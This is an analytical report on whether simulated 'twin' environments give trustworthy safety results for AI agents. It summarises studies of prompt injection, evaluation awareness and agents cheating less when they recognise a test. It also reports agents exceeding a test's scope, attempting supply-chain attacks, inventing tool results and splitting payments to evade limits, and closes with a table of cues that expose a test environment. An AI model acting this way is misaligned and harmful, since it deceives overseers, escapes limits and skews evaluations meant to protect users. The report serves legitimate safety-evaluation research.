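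A properly closed sandbox could also have hidden this leak, because it would have blocked the request to Google, and a judge checking the destination for stolen data would have found none. The judge therefore also needs to read the log of blocked requests. It should also flag attempts to use features that the twin lacks, so that a person can decide whether those attempts would have done harm in the original.

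Testers can't make up for an unfaithful twin by asking the agent what it would do. *Mind the GAP* (2026) measured how often models that gave a safe answer in text still made a forbidden tool call. The share ranged from 1.0% for Claude with a prompt that stressed safety to 79.3% for GPT-5.2 with a prompt that encouraged tool use.

The shop can find many missing affordances before testing by comparing the twin with the vendor's settings pages, tool documentation and list of permissions. It doesn't have to build all of them, but it should list the missing ones next to the result, because the test can't detect harm an agent could do through them.

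### Small mismatches over a long run

Even a twin with every important feature will sometimes respond differently from its original. If each step has an independent probability e of a mismatch, a run of T steps has none with probability

(1 − e)^T.

If a twin differs from its original at 1% of steps, about 61% of 50-step runs will have no mismatches, but only 13% of 200-step runs will. For 95% of 200-step runs to have none, the twin could differ at only about one step in 3,900, which nobody is likely to achieve with a copied online service.

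However, mismatches aren't independent. One faulty feature can cause the same mismatch a dozen times in one run and never appear in another. For the same average number of mismatches, this clustering leaves more runs without any mismatch than the formula predicts. But the affected runs may be the ones that use a dangerous feature.

Most mismatches don't matter. The agent will probably do the same thing whether the tracker returns "Ticket closed" or "Closed successfully", but it may do something different if the tracker returns "1 ticket skipped". The shop should count only the mismatches that change what the agent does or how much harm results.

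Since the twin can save and restore its state, testers can measure how a mismatch affects a run. They stop the run at a mismatch, such as one found by differential testing, and make two copies. One copy continues with the twin's response, and the other with the original's response and resulting state. Both run to the end, because a small difference may only matter twenty steps later. Agents' behavior varies from run to run, so testers need to repeat each version several times and look for a difference larger than the normal variation.

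Testers should compare the harm done in the twin and the original, as well as the agent's actions. The same action may leak data in the original but not in the twin, as with the tracker's emails to copied-in colleagues.

If only one mismatch in twenty changes an action or the harm, the relevant e is 0.05% instead of 1%, and about 90% of 200-step runs contain no mismatch that matters. Such a twin is usable for many purposes, even though 87% of its 200-step runs contain at least one mismatch of some kind.

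### When the right rate hides the wrong failures

Errors in a twin can make a safety test miss real failures or produce failures that would not have happened in the original. The following calculation uses invented numbers to show how much these errors can change the result.

Let p be the true failure rate, meaning the share of runs that would fail in the original. Let s be the share of those failures that the twin reproduces and the judge detects. Let f be the false alarm rate, the share of runs that would be safe in the original but count as failures in the twin. The observed failure rate is then

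q = s p + f (1 − p).

A medical test that misses some patients and gives a false alarm for some healthy people follows the same formula. With p = 2%, s = 0.6 and f = 1%, 10,000 runs would come out like this:

| | Would fail in the original | Would be safe in the original | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as a failure in the twin | 120 | 98 | 218 |
| Counted as safe in the twin | 80 | 9,702 | 9,782 |
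| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The observed failure rate is 2.18%, close to the true 2%, because the missed failures and false alarms nearly cancel out. The twin missed 40% of the real failures, and about 45% of the observed failures are false.

Liu, Chen and colleagues define the gap between simulation and reality as the difference between a measure's value in one and its value in the other. The gap here is only 0.18 percentage points, but a developer who used the twin to repair the agent would spend almost half of her time on problems that don't exist. If she halved the true failure rate to 1%, the rate observed in the twin would fall only to 1.59%, and she might conclude that her repairs had mostly failed.

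If s and f are known and s is greater than f, the formula can be inverted:

p = (q − f) / (s − f).

With the numbers above, this gives (2.18% − 1%) / (60% − 1%) = 2%. When failures are rare, a small error in f can change the estimate a lot. If the shop believed that f was 1.5% instead of 1%, it would estimate a true rate of about 1.2%.

The formula also shows when a comparison between two agents is safe. If s and f are the same for both,

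q_A − q_B = (s − f)(p_A − p_B),

so the twin shrinks the difference between them but keeps the order. If s differs, the order can change. Suppose agent A fails on 2% of tickets, mostly through email forwarding, which the twin lacks, so that s is 0.4. Agent B fails on 1%, mostly by paying twice, which the twin reproduces well, so that s is 0.9. With f at 1% for both, the observed rates are 1.78% for A and 1.89% for B. The more dangerous agent looks slightly safer.

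### Zero failures in 300 runs

In the opening example, the agent made no wrong payment in 300 runs. If the runs are independent, the shop can say with 95% confidence that q is below about 1%, as with the 300 differential tests of the tracker, but the owner wants to know about p.

Setting f to zero is the cautious choice, because any false alarms would leave less room for real failures within that 1%. The formula then becomes p = q / s. In these equally illustrative cases, the same clean result means quite different things:

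| Share of real failures reproduced (s) | Upper limit on the true failure rate | Clean runs needed to bring the limit down to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1% | 300 |
| 0.6 | 1.7% | 500 |
| 0.2 | 5% | 1,500 |

If the shop handles 1,000 refunds a month, the limit is 17 wrong payments a month when s is 0.6 and 50 when s is 0.2. Supporting a limit of one in a thousand requires 3,000 clean runs in a perfect twin, but 5,000 when s is 0.6.

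More runs can make up for a low s only if the twin reproduces every kind of failure at least sometimes. An overall s of 0.6 could mean that the twin catches 60% of each kind, or that it catches every double payment but no leaks through forwarding. In the second case, 300 clean runs are good evidence against double payments but no evidence against forwarding leaks. The shop should therefore estimate s separately for each kind of failure it cares about.

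### Estimating s and f when the original is off limits

Running the same tests in the twin and the original would give s and f, but the shop built the twin because it couldn't safely run them in the original. According to Sargent, validation depends most on whether people can observe the original. The shop can observe a good deal of it without letting the agent act there.

Past mistakes can provide a first estimate of the share of errors that testing in the twin would catch. Suppose the records contain 20 wrong refunds, made by staff or an earlier agent. A programmer recreates the starting state of each in the twin, performs the same actions and checks whether the judge flags the result. If it flags 12, the estimate is 60%. With so few cases, the true share could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%, so the upper limit on the error rate after 300 clean runs could be between 1.2% and 2.8%. The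 records also omit mistakes that nobody noticed, and a twin may be especially bad at reproducing those.

This exercise tests only the software and the judge. For a failure to appear in a real test, the agent must also make the mistake in the twin. So s is roughly how often the agent makes the same mistake in the twin, multiplied by how often the twin and the judge then register it. If these shares are 0.8 and 0.75, s is about 0.6. An agent that recognises the twin as a test and behaves better can lower the first share a lot, even if the software is perfect.

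To measure both together, the shop can let the agent handle live tickets while a person approves each refund. Jia and colleagues recommend such approval for consequential actions when tests involve real work. Each refund the person blocks is a real failure that did no harm. The shop can load that ticket into the twin, with the customer's details removed, and see how often the agent makes the same mistake. If the agent fails on 2% of tickets, the shop would need about 1,000 supervised tickets to collect 20 failures. If it fails on one in 10,000, the shop would need about 200,000, which is impractical.

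False alarms are easier to study, because there are usually few flagged runs and people can check them all. They can repeat the agent's actions in a trial workspace, using one-penny refunds between the shop's own accounts, or compare each step with the vendor's documentation. If a share v of the flagged runs turns out to be false, then

p = q (1 − v) / s,

and the shop no longer needs f. In the earlier example, this is 2.18% × 0.55 / 0.6, or 2% again. Only s remains uncertain, and it is the harder number to find because it concerns failures that the twin didn't show.

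Some real environments are off limits even for a harmless trial. *SafeSearch* (2025) tests web-search agents, which may believe an unreliable page. Pushing such a page up the rankings of a real search engine could mislead ordinary users, so the tests simulate the attack by adding one unreliable website to the end of the agent's search results. They therefore don't measure how often a real attacker would get a page into the results, or how high it would rank. *SafeSearch* calls this setup conservative because the agent can still check the page against later searches.

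If the shop can't estimate s, it should publish the upper limit for several values, as in the table above, instead of quietly assuming that s is 1. It also matters who makes the estimate. Sargent prefers the model's users or an independent team to its developers, and recommends an independent team when mistakes would be costly. He thinks that team should start work while the model is still being built. The coding agent that wrote an automatically built twin should not decide how many failures the twin misses.

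### Keeping up with the original

These estimates apply to only one version of the original. Sargent says engineers must repeat verification and validation whenever they change a model. Repeating them is just as necessary when the original changes, but the refund twin receives no live data that would reveal such a change.

Suppose each of the four systems the shop copied has a 2% chance per week of a change that affects refunds. If the changes are independent, the chance of no such change in 13 weeks is 0.98^52, or about 35%. The 2% is invented, but a twin that depends on several outside services can go out of date much faster than a copy of any one of them.

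Drift can lower s or raise f. If the payments service adds instant payouts, the agent can now fail in a way that the twin can't reproduce, and s falls. If the vendor starts blocking duplicate refunds, they still count as failures in the twin, and f rises. The twin itself hasn't changed, so the observed rate q may not change either, and rerunning the old safety tests won't reveal the drift.

Singh and colleagues recommend monitoring for drift and deciding in advance what should trigger a recalibration. They warn that a live connection can make a twin seem current even after its data sources have changed. The shop could rerun a fixed set of differential tests in its trial workspace every week, and read the vendors' release notes for new features that those tests don't cover. If the shop lists the features each safety result depends on, a change to email forwarding would invalidate the result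 about leaks but not the one about double payments.

The twin can also become inadequate even if the original doesn't change. A more capable agent may find settings pages that the old one never opened, where nobody has compared the twin with the original. Or the shop may give the agent a new job, such as updating customers' bank details. The old validation covered refunds, so the shop has to validate the twin again for the new job before it relies on another 300 clean runs.

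## Do results from twins carry over to real environments?

The most direct way to validate the refund twin would be to run the same agent on the same tickets in the twin and in the real shop, then compare the wrong payments it makes in each. Hardly anyone has published such a comparison. The closest, from OpenAI, replays chats instead of copying a workplace, and the other evidence is weaker.

### What a paired test would need

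Testers would have to start each ticket from the same state in both environments, with the same customer, order and permissions, and use the same judge to score both runs. They would also need to repeat each ticket several times. If an agent pays wrongly on half of its attempts at a ticket, one run in the twin and one in the shop will have different outcomes half the time, even if the twin is perfect.

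*"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) argues that a fair comparison between agents needs matching conditions, not identical runs. The same is true when comparing a twin with the real environment. Exact replays may be impossible anyway. *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks* (2025), which describes the test set RAS-Eval, notes that some real tools are nondeterministic, so the same call can have different results.

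A paired test needs many more runs when failures are rare. Suppose the agent pays wrongly on 2% of tickets in the shop and 1% in the twin. An 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% significance level requires about 2,300 runs in each environment. If an attack succeeds in 40% of runs in the shop and 20% in the twin, about 80 runs in each are enough. A shop trying this should therefore start with attacks that usually work, aimed at its own test accounts.

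### Studies that come close

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared the harm the same agent does on the same safety tasks in an automatically built twin and in its original. RAS-Eval can run its tests with either simulated or real tools, but the survey of safety benchmarks by Li, Fung and colleagues gives only its average attack success rate, 73.4%, without separate rates for each kind of tool. *LivePI* (2026) attacks an agent that has a live browser and working test accounts on Gmail, WhatsApp, Slack and Telegram. This setup could serve as the live half of a paired test, and it shows that testers can attack an agent on real services without involving strangers.

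AISI, the British institute behind Inspect, has seen similar failures on the live internet and in simulation. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber evaluation in July 2026 in which agents were deliberately given open internet access. According to Scientific American, agents went outside the scope of the test 19 times, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The most serious case was an attempted supply-chain attack, which means planting harmful code in software the target relies on. According to AISI's technical paper, quoted by Willison, the agent created a GitHub account and tried to win over the maintainer of an open-source project. The maintainer rejected its code.

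AISI later looked for such attacks in a simulation. GPT-6 Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

The same kind of failure therefore happened in both settings, which is a good sign that simulation can help find failures. The rates can't be compared, though, because the July figure includes every action outside the test's scope, while the later one includes only completed attacks. Whether an attack is completed also depends on the people the agent tries to deceive, and simulated developers may be easier to fool than the real maintainer was.

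Testers more often list the differences between a simulation and reality than measure their effects. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists them for a simulated company network that two OpenAI models took over. The network had no security staff responding to attacks, no real users, no cloud login services and none of the clutter that old systems accumulate. A misconfigured router also gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended. Security staff would probably make a real network harder to take over, while old clutter might make it easier. The list does not show how much these differences would change the success rate.

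### Forecasting how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, compares forecasts of a model's misbehaviour with what the model did after release. OpenAI takes a real ChatGPT conversation with an older model, cuts it off after one of the user's messages, and has the new model write the next reply. A grading model checks the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as inventing tool results, claiming to have done work it hadn't finished, or writing hateful content. The share of bad replies is the forecast. After release, the same grader checks the new model's real replies.

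Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four versions of GPT-5, from August 2025 to March 2026. They used only chats from people who let OpenAI use their data, removed identifying details, and left out business customers and conversations with attached files.

The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies. "Calculator hacking" means that the model uses the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search.

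| Misbehaviour | Real rate of the previous model, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate of GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating facts it had reason to think false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first forecast is impressive because the rate had tripled since the previous model. The last is 21 times too low. Across 60 forecasts for three versions of GPT-5, the predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but even rough forecasts would correlate strongly with the real rates, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times more common than others.

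The replays mostly predicted real rates of misbehaviour better than OpenAI's usual test set. That set consists of difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave, and it covers nine of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. When a real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays correctly predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases and the test set in 7. The replays also gave better estimates of GPT-5.4's rates for six of the nine kinds.

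A much simpler method, which assumes that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one, did about as well overall. The replays beat it for 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but their average score was no better. They did beat it in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and these larger changes are the ones a developer most wants to know about before a release.

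Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. They revised the method after the release and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real results. The March forecasts didn't beat either the test set or the simple assumption by a statistically reliable margin. The April forecasts clearly beat the test set, but the lead shrank once the team corrected a mistake that had made the test set look worse. The revised method may well be better, but it has not yet been shown to work on an unreleased model.

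### Realistic conversations in the wrong environment

The forecasts could be wrong for two reasons. People may have talked to GPT-5.4 differently than to GPT-5.2, whose conversations the forecasts used. Or the system that replayed the conversations may have differed from the one that runs ChatGPT. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also took conversations people had with GPT-5.4 and replayed them using the same model.

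| Rates compared | What differs |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 replaying its own conversations, and GPT-5.4 in real use | the environment |
| GPT-5.4 replaying GPT-5.2's conversations, and GPT-5.4 replaying its own | the conversations |

The first comparison comes closest to a paired safety test of a copied environment, because it uses the same model, grader and source of conversations. The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect that the replay software differed from the real service, and say they have since fixed the difference.

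If an ordinary chat service is this hard to reproduce from the inside, realistic tickets alone won't make the refund twin accurate. The shop can borrow the method if it already uses an agent. It would load last month's tickets into the twin, run the same agent on them, and compare the wrong payments in the twin with those the agent made in the real shop. If the two error rates are far apart, the shop shouldn't trust the twin's forecast for a new agent.

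The study has limits that matter more for agents than for chatbots. Each replay covers a single reply, while a refund agent makes many calls that each depend on the last. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns early on and saw no meaningful improvement, but those were conversations, in which replies don't move money. The same grader labels both the replays and the real replies, so if it misses half of all lies in both, the forecast will look accurate even though both rates are too low. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations probably won't appear among a million replays.

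Outside testers don't have OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The result is useful to independent auditors, but it provides little evidence about agents, whose work leaves few public records.

### A simulator that passes for the real thing

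Replaying an agent's work is harder, because the files and services its tools depend on have since changed, and an unreleased model can't safely act on the live ones. Williams and colleagues therefore built a tool simulator and tried it on about 120,000 runs that OpenAI employees had made with Codex, the company's coding agent.

GPT-5.4 plays the tools, as in the simulated tools described earlier, but it has four aids:

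- the original run, so that it can return the same result if the agent makes the same call
- the code as it stood at the time, in a container where the simulator can execute commands
- a searchable database of real tool calls and responses from other runs
- read-only access to network services, to see what they would probably have returned

The simulator is therefore a hybrid, since the container computes many of the responses and the model supplies the rest.

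The realism test mentioned earlier used this simulator. Another copy of GPT-5.4, the discriminator, was given the beginning of a run followed by the real and simulated endings in random order, and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of the four aids, and 49.5% of the time when it had all four. The discriminator wasn't easy to fool, because the team had spent eight rounds alternately improving its instructions and the simulator's.

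That is a real achievement, but it doesn't prove that safety rates in the simulation match the real ones. Suppose a certain failure occurs in a share ε of real runs. A simulator reproduces everything else perfectly but never produces this failure. The discriminator can identify the real ending when it contains the failure, and has to guess the rest of the time. It will therefore choose the simulated ending with probability

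(1 − ε) / 2.

If ε is 1%, this comes to 49.5%, the score OpenAI's simulator achieved. A simulator could get that score and still miss every case of a failure that occurs in one run in a hundred. Most steps in most runs are harmless, so a test of average realism mainly measures how well the simulator handles harmless steps.

The discriminator might also miss differences that another reader would notice, especially since the same model wrote the simulated responses.

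Williams and colleagues also compared the rates of misbehaviour directly, which is better evidence. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own runs with simulated tools, its rates were similar to those in real use by employees. But this was the simulator's easiest case, because a model repeating its own work will often make the same calls, and the simulator can then copy the real responses. The original run helps less when a new model takes a very different path, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge, and a new kind of failure is likely to start that way.

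### Are agents less safe in more faithful environments?

In their survey of 40 safety benchmarks, Li, Fung and colleagues conclude that more faithful environments "consistently report higher unsafe rates" than less faithful ones that test similar risks. If that is right, finding no unsafe behavior in a crude twin is even less reassuring than it seems.

They sort the benchmarks by environment. In 34 of them, agents use structured or imitation tools in a sandbox. Four run real tools in containers, one uses live systems, and one, ToolEmu, has a language model simulate the tools. With only five benchmarks in the two most faithful groups, there isn't much to compare. The conclusion rests mainly on OpenAgentSafety's high unsafe rates and ToolEmu's lower one, which differ in almost every respect:

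| | OpenAgentSafety | ToolEmu |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe rate cited | 50% to 86% | 23.9% |
| Agents it describes | all seven models | only the safest agent |
| Runs it counts | those that reached the dangerous part | all test cases |
| Tasks | 356, though the cited range covers only harmless requests | 144 |
| Tools | real programs in containers | simulated by GPT-4 |

The first three rows alone account for much of the gap. Claude Sonnet 4 was the safest model in OpenAgentSafety by this measure, and it behaved unsafely in 29.6% of all tasks. That is close to ToolEmu's 23.9%, although the two figures come from different tasks, models and judges.

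Other entries in the survey suggest the opposite. In Agent-SafetyBench, which uses simulated environments, agents behaved safely in only 30.4% of cases on average. WASP, the one benchmark on live systems, found that agents often failed to carry out an attack because they weren't competent enough. A realistic environment can therefore make an agent look safer if it is too hard for the agent to navigate.

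Li, Fung and colleagues do not control for these differences when they compare levels of fidelity, though they describe their figures as reported results rather than new measurements. Even benchmarks with the same metric may count different things, as *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) shows for attack success rates. One variant counts an attack as successful if any of several rewritten prompts works, while a related measure only checks whether a malicious record enters the agent's memory.

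They also ran the same 12 models on four benchmarks, and the four rankings hardly agreed. Kendall's W, which is 0 for unrelated rankings and 1 for identical ones, was 0.10. But the benchmarks cover different dangers, from harmful requests to pressure to meet a target, so the experiment tests whether one benchmark can stand in for another and doesn't isolate the effect of fidelity to real environments.

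Some of the survey's scores also need checking. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed none of the injected instructions in InjecAgent, a sandboxed test, but have a 100% attack success rate in AgentDojo, which the survey classes as containerized. Li, Fung and colleagues interpret the AgentDojo result as real vulnerability because the models rank similarly across most of its workspaces. But the ranks would be just as consistent if someone had mistaken the rate of resisted attacks for the rate of successful ones. Reversing AgentDojo's scores would also make the four rankings agree much better, so somebody should check the individual runs before relying on this result.

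Faithful environments may still reveal more harm, since they contain more confusing data and more ways to cause damage. Someone could test this by running OpenAgentSafety's tasks with simulated tools instead of real programs, keeping the models and judges the same.

### Refusing in words, paying in practice

In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) held the task, the rules and the model constant. They asked two older open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, to transfer money at a simulated bank. The rules limited each transfer to $1,000 and banned splitting a larger sum into several payments. Each model received 250 requests under each of three conditions, which gives the 1,500 "scenarios" the paper reports. In one condition the model could only answer in text. In the other two it had a working transfer tool, and the bank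 carried out forbidden transfers in one and blocked them in the other.

The table gives the percentage of requests on which each model broke the rules. A model without tools broke them by giving advice that violated them, and a model with tools by attempting or making a forbidden transfer.

| Kind of request | Llama, text only | Llama, with tools | Mistral, text only | Mistral, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
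| Plain | 0 | 63 | 0 | 0 |
| Transfer described as an internal adjustment | 0 | 85 | 0 | 76 |
| Arithmetic needed first | 0 | 82 | 18 | 57 |
| Claimed authority | 0 | 44 | 2 | 26 |
| Emergency | 0 | 12 | 18 | 18 |

A model refused to transfer $2,000 because of the limit when asked in text, but made two payments of $1,000 when it had the tool. This is good evidence that the ability to act changes what a model does, and it agrees with the gap between words and tool calls that *Mind the GAP* measured. The effect isn't universal, since Mistral did no worse with tools on plain requests or emergencies. Mistral's text answers also weren't perfectly compliant, although the paper's summary reports perfect compliance in text for both models.

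The difference between the two banks is harder to interpret. On requests that needed arithmetic, Llama attempted forbidden transfers in 82% of cases at the bank that blocked them, but completed them in only 41% at the bank that allowed them. Yu and colleagues conclude that guardrails hide many attempted violations, but blocking can't explain the lower figure at the permissive bank, which blocks nothing. The models supposedly received the same prompts and observations at both banks and used settings meant to remove randomness. In the printed example, however, the model's first transfer is $1,000 at one bank and $2,000 at the other, so something other than blocking must have differed.

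The experiment supports the earlier warning about missing affordances in twins. If the refund twin has no button for changing a bank account, an agent's refusal to change one is weak evidence of what it would do if it had the button. The experiment compared having no tools with having simulated ones. All three conditions used an imaginary bank, so it doesn't show whether an agent behaves the same way with a simulated transfer tool as with a real one. A test of a twin would have to make that comparison.

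### Equal task success, unequal harm

Researchers have tested whether task success carries over to real environments more often than they have tested whether safety does. Xi and colleagues tested task success this way for C-World's simulated tools, and Wu and colleagues compared AutoWebWorld's invented sites with live ones. Chae and colleagues measured whether practice on VeriEnv's copies made agents better at using the web. These results are useful for training an agent or predicting how useful it will be, but they can't replace a comparison of the harm agents do in the copies and in the real environments.

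Suppose the refund agent handles 90 of 100 tickets correctly in both the twin and the shop. In the twin, it gives up on the other ten and asks a colleague for help. In the shop, where the payments service is slower to confirm refunds, the agent refunds those ten customers twice. The success rate is the same in both, but the rate of harm rises from 0% in the twin to 10% in the shop.

The best paired study of task success, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 language models playing users with 451 real people, on the same 165 tasks and with the same agent. The simulated users were more alike and more cooperative than the real people. They gave more information at the start and objected less often when something went wrong, and these differences can change how often the agent succeeds. The models also often rated the agent's work higher than people did.

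The study didn't measure safety, but its findings suggest that a twin could make an agent look safer or less safe than it is. A real customer who gives only half an order number forces the agent to guess whose order it is, and a wrong guess can send money to the wrong person. A simulated customer who gives the full number removes that danger. Conversely, a real customer who objects to a wrong refund gives the agent a chance to reverse it, but a more agreeable simulated customer may not.

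Researchers who already run the same tasks in real and simulated environments could also measure safety. They would need to add a judge for harm, and probably some deliberate hazards, since ordinary tasks may produce too few failures to compare. With test accounts like those in *LivePI*, the shop could plant the same malicious complaint in its trial workspace and in its twin, run the agent 80 times in each, and compare how often the agent obeys it.

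## Can the tested model tell a twin from the real thing?

If the agent obeyed the malicious complaint twice as often in the trial workspace as in the twin, the twin's software might be to blame, or the agent might have noticed which of the two it was in. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness", and they measure three different things under that name: whether a model can tell a test from real work when asked, whether it mentions the test unprompted, and whether it acts differently because it recognizes the test. Only the third distorts a safety result, but it is the hardest to measure, so most published numbers are about the first two.

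### When somebody asks

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models the records of 746 conversations and agent runs, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about every record, such as whether its main purpose was to get something useful or to assess the model. Detection was measured by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google beat its predecessors.

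Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues treat these scores as an upper bound on what a model notices by itself, because a model that can't tell when asked is unlikely to notice unprompted. This assumes the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested. The results also depend heavily on how the question is worded. GPT-5.4 almost never identified tasks from two benchmarks as tests when asked about the motive behind them, but it usually did when asked where the same records came from. Only 98 of the 413 test records were agent runs, so the scores mostly reflect chats. An earlier benchmark, from 2025, found agent runs easier to recognise, with AUROCs of up to 0.95 compared with 0.83 overall.

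### Without being asked

Agents mention being tested, without being asked, far more often in tests than in real work. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, who tested whether six models heed warnings and compared the results with similar real Codex sessions. The models mentioned a test in their reasoning in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test runs and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real sessions, so agents also sometimes mistake real work for a test.

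After its July incident, AISI tested eight models in 100 simulated security exercises, with Claude Opus 5 writing the tools' responses. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included a statement that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the other models.

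They distinguish this simulation awareness from the suspicion that somebody is testing the model's conduct. A test may exaggerate the danger if the agent thinks the customers are fake, since it then has less reason to be careful with their money, but may hide the danger if the agent thinks its honesty is being graded and so has more reason to be honest. Mythos 5 voiced suspicion of a conduct test in only 2% of runs, but when AISI asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it named a test of alignment (whether a model behaves as its makers intend) 45% of the time.

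An agent's silence is thus weak evidence that it takes the twin for the real environment. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model remarked on testing significantly more than earlier models did, while the card for Mythos 5 says that model didn't always voice its awareness. Claude Opus 4.6 made fewer such remarks than its predecessor, but thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the system card as saying that it could often tell the difference anyway. Researchers with access to a model's internals can look there for signs that it distinguishes tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activity, and every classifier separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7.

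### When the belief changes the behaviour

An experimenter can check whether an agent's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour by changing only what the agent believes. In November 2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this by adding one line to a task in which agents could cheat, telling them that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

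The post calls these results tentative, and they come from a single task. But Fable 5.2 also hardly ever cheated in most of peralice's other traps, then cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring method. It may have cheated so rarely in the traps because it recognised them, rather than because it had become honest.

Awareness of being tested can also make an agent look worse. In Hsu and Arnesen's study, all six models heeded warnings 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points less often in the test than in real use. The purpose they guessed for the test mattered most. Models succeeded in 61.3% of runs where they correctly guessed that it tested heeding warnings, but in 22.8% of runs where they thought it tested resisting prompt injection, presumably because a warning in a file looks much like an injected instruction. Infobae notes that the test runs were only approximately matched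 with real ones.

*SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control robots, found the more familiar pattern of a model acting more safely when it suspects a test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the dangerous episodes in which it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. This correlation doesn't show that suspicion made the model act more safely, because the most obviously dangerous episodes may make a model both suspicious and careful.

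A short calculation shows how much this could matter to the refund shop. Let a be the share of runs in the twin in which the agent suspects a test, and b the share at work. Let p₁ be its failure rate when it suspects a test and p₀ its failure rate when it doesn't. If the twin is otherwise perfect, and the suspicion itself causes the difference,

failure rate in the twin = a p₁ + (1 − a) p₀

failure rate in the shop = b p₁ + (1 − b) p₀.

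With a at 70% and b at 10%, both within the ranges Hsu and Arnesen found, and invented failure rates of 1% and 4%, the twin shows 1.9% and the shop suffers 3.7%. The difference between the two is

(a − b)(p₀ − p₁).

Testers can therefore shrink the error by making the twin harder to recognise, which brings a closer to b, or by working with agents that behave the same either way, for which p₀ and p₁ are equal.

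Published measurements rarely give all four numbers. Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Opus 4.8 that hints of awareness seemed to have only modest effects on behaviour. For the later Mythos 5.2, Anthropic examined the model's internals during automated audits and found that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of them, up from 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the Mythos 5.2 system card for giving almost no information about whether those choices became safer or less safe, or by how much.

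### What gives a twin away

Models' explanations are a useful source of cues that distinguish tests from real use. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) studied Petri, Anthropic's open-source tool for auditing models, in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*. In Petri, one model (the auditor) invents a scenario and plays the user and the tools for the model being tested. The researchers gave a judging model pairs of records, one from an audit and one from real use, and asked which was real. When the judge spotted the audit, it often explained that the record was too clean, the user behaved unrealistically, the pressure seemed artificial or the tools contradicted themselves.

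*Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) collected cues that revealed a simulated habitat to the agents in charge of it. The equipment readings started at zero because the simulated machines had never run, and two consecutive readings had the same timestamp. The builders ran the simulation for 24 hours before the agent's first shift and added a short delay to every tool call. The agents then stopped calling the habitat a simulation in their reports, but the paper notes that this doesn't prove they believed it was real.

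| Cue | In the refund twin | Source | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd addresses | the tracker has a test address | Google | use the real address inside the sandbox |
| Pages that don't respond | the "Export" button does nothing | Google | have critic agents find and repair them |
| Placeholder names and other synthetic data | "Test Customer 4" | Infobae | generate records that resemble the shop's own |
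| Data too tidy | every complaint gives a full order number | Kissane and colleagues | copy the gaps and mistakes in real tickets |
| Data too sparse | no refunds before this morning | *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* | run the twin for some weeks of simulated time first |
| Contradictory responses | a refund succeeds, then disappears | Infobae, Kissane and colleagues | let a program keep the accounts |
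| A temptation placed too conveniently | a note beside the payout button says that nobody checks the log | Infobae | rewrite the scenario, which may not be enough |

A builder can remove the first six because they are faults in the copy. The last is part of the scenario, so it would make the tested model suspicious even in a perfect twin.
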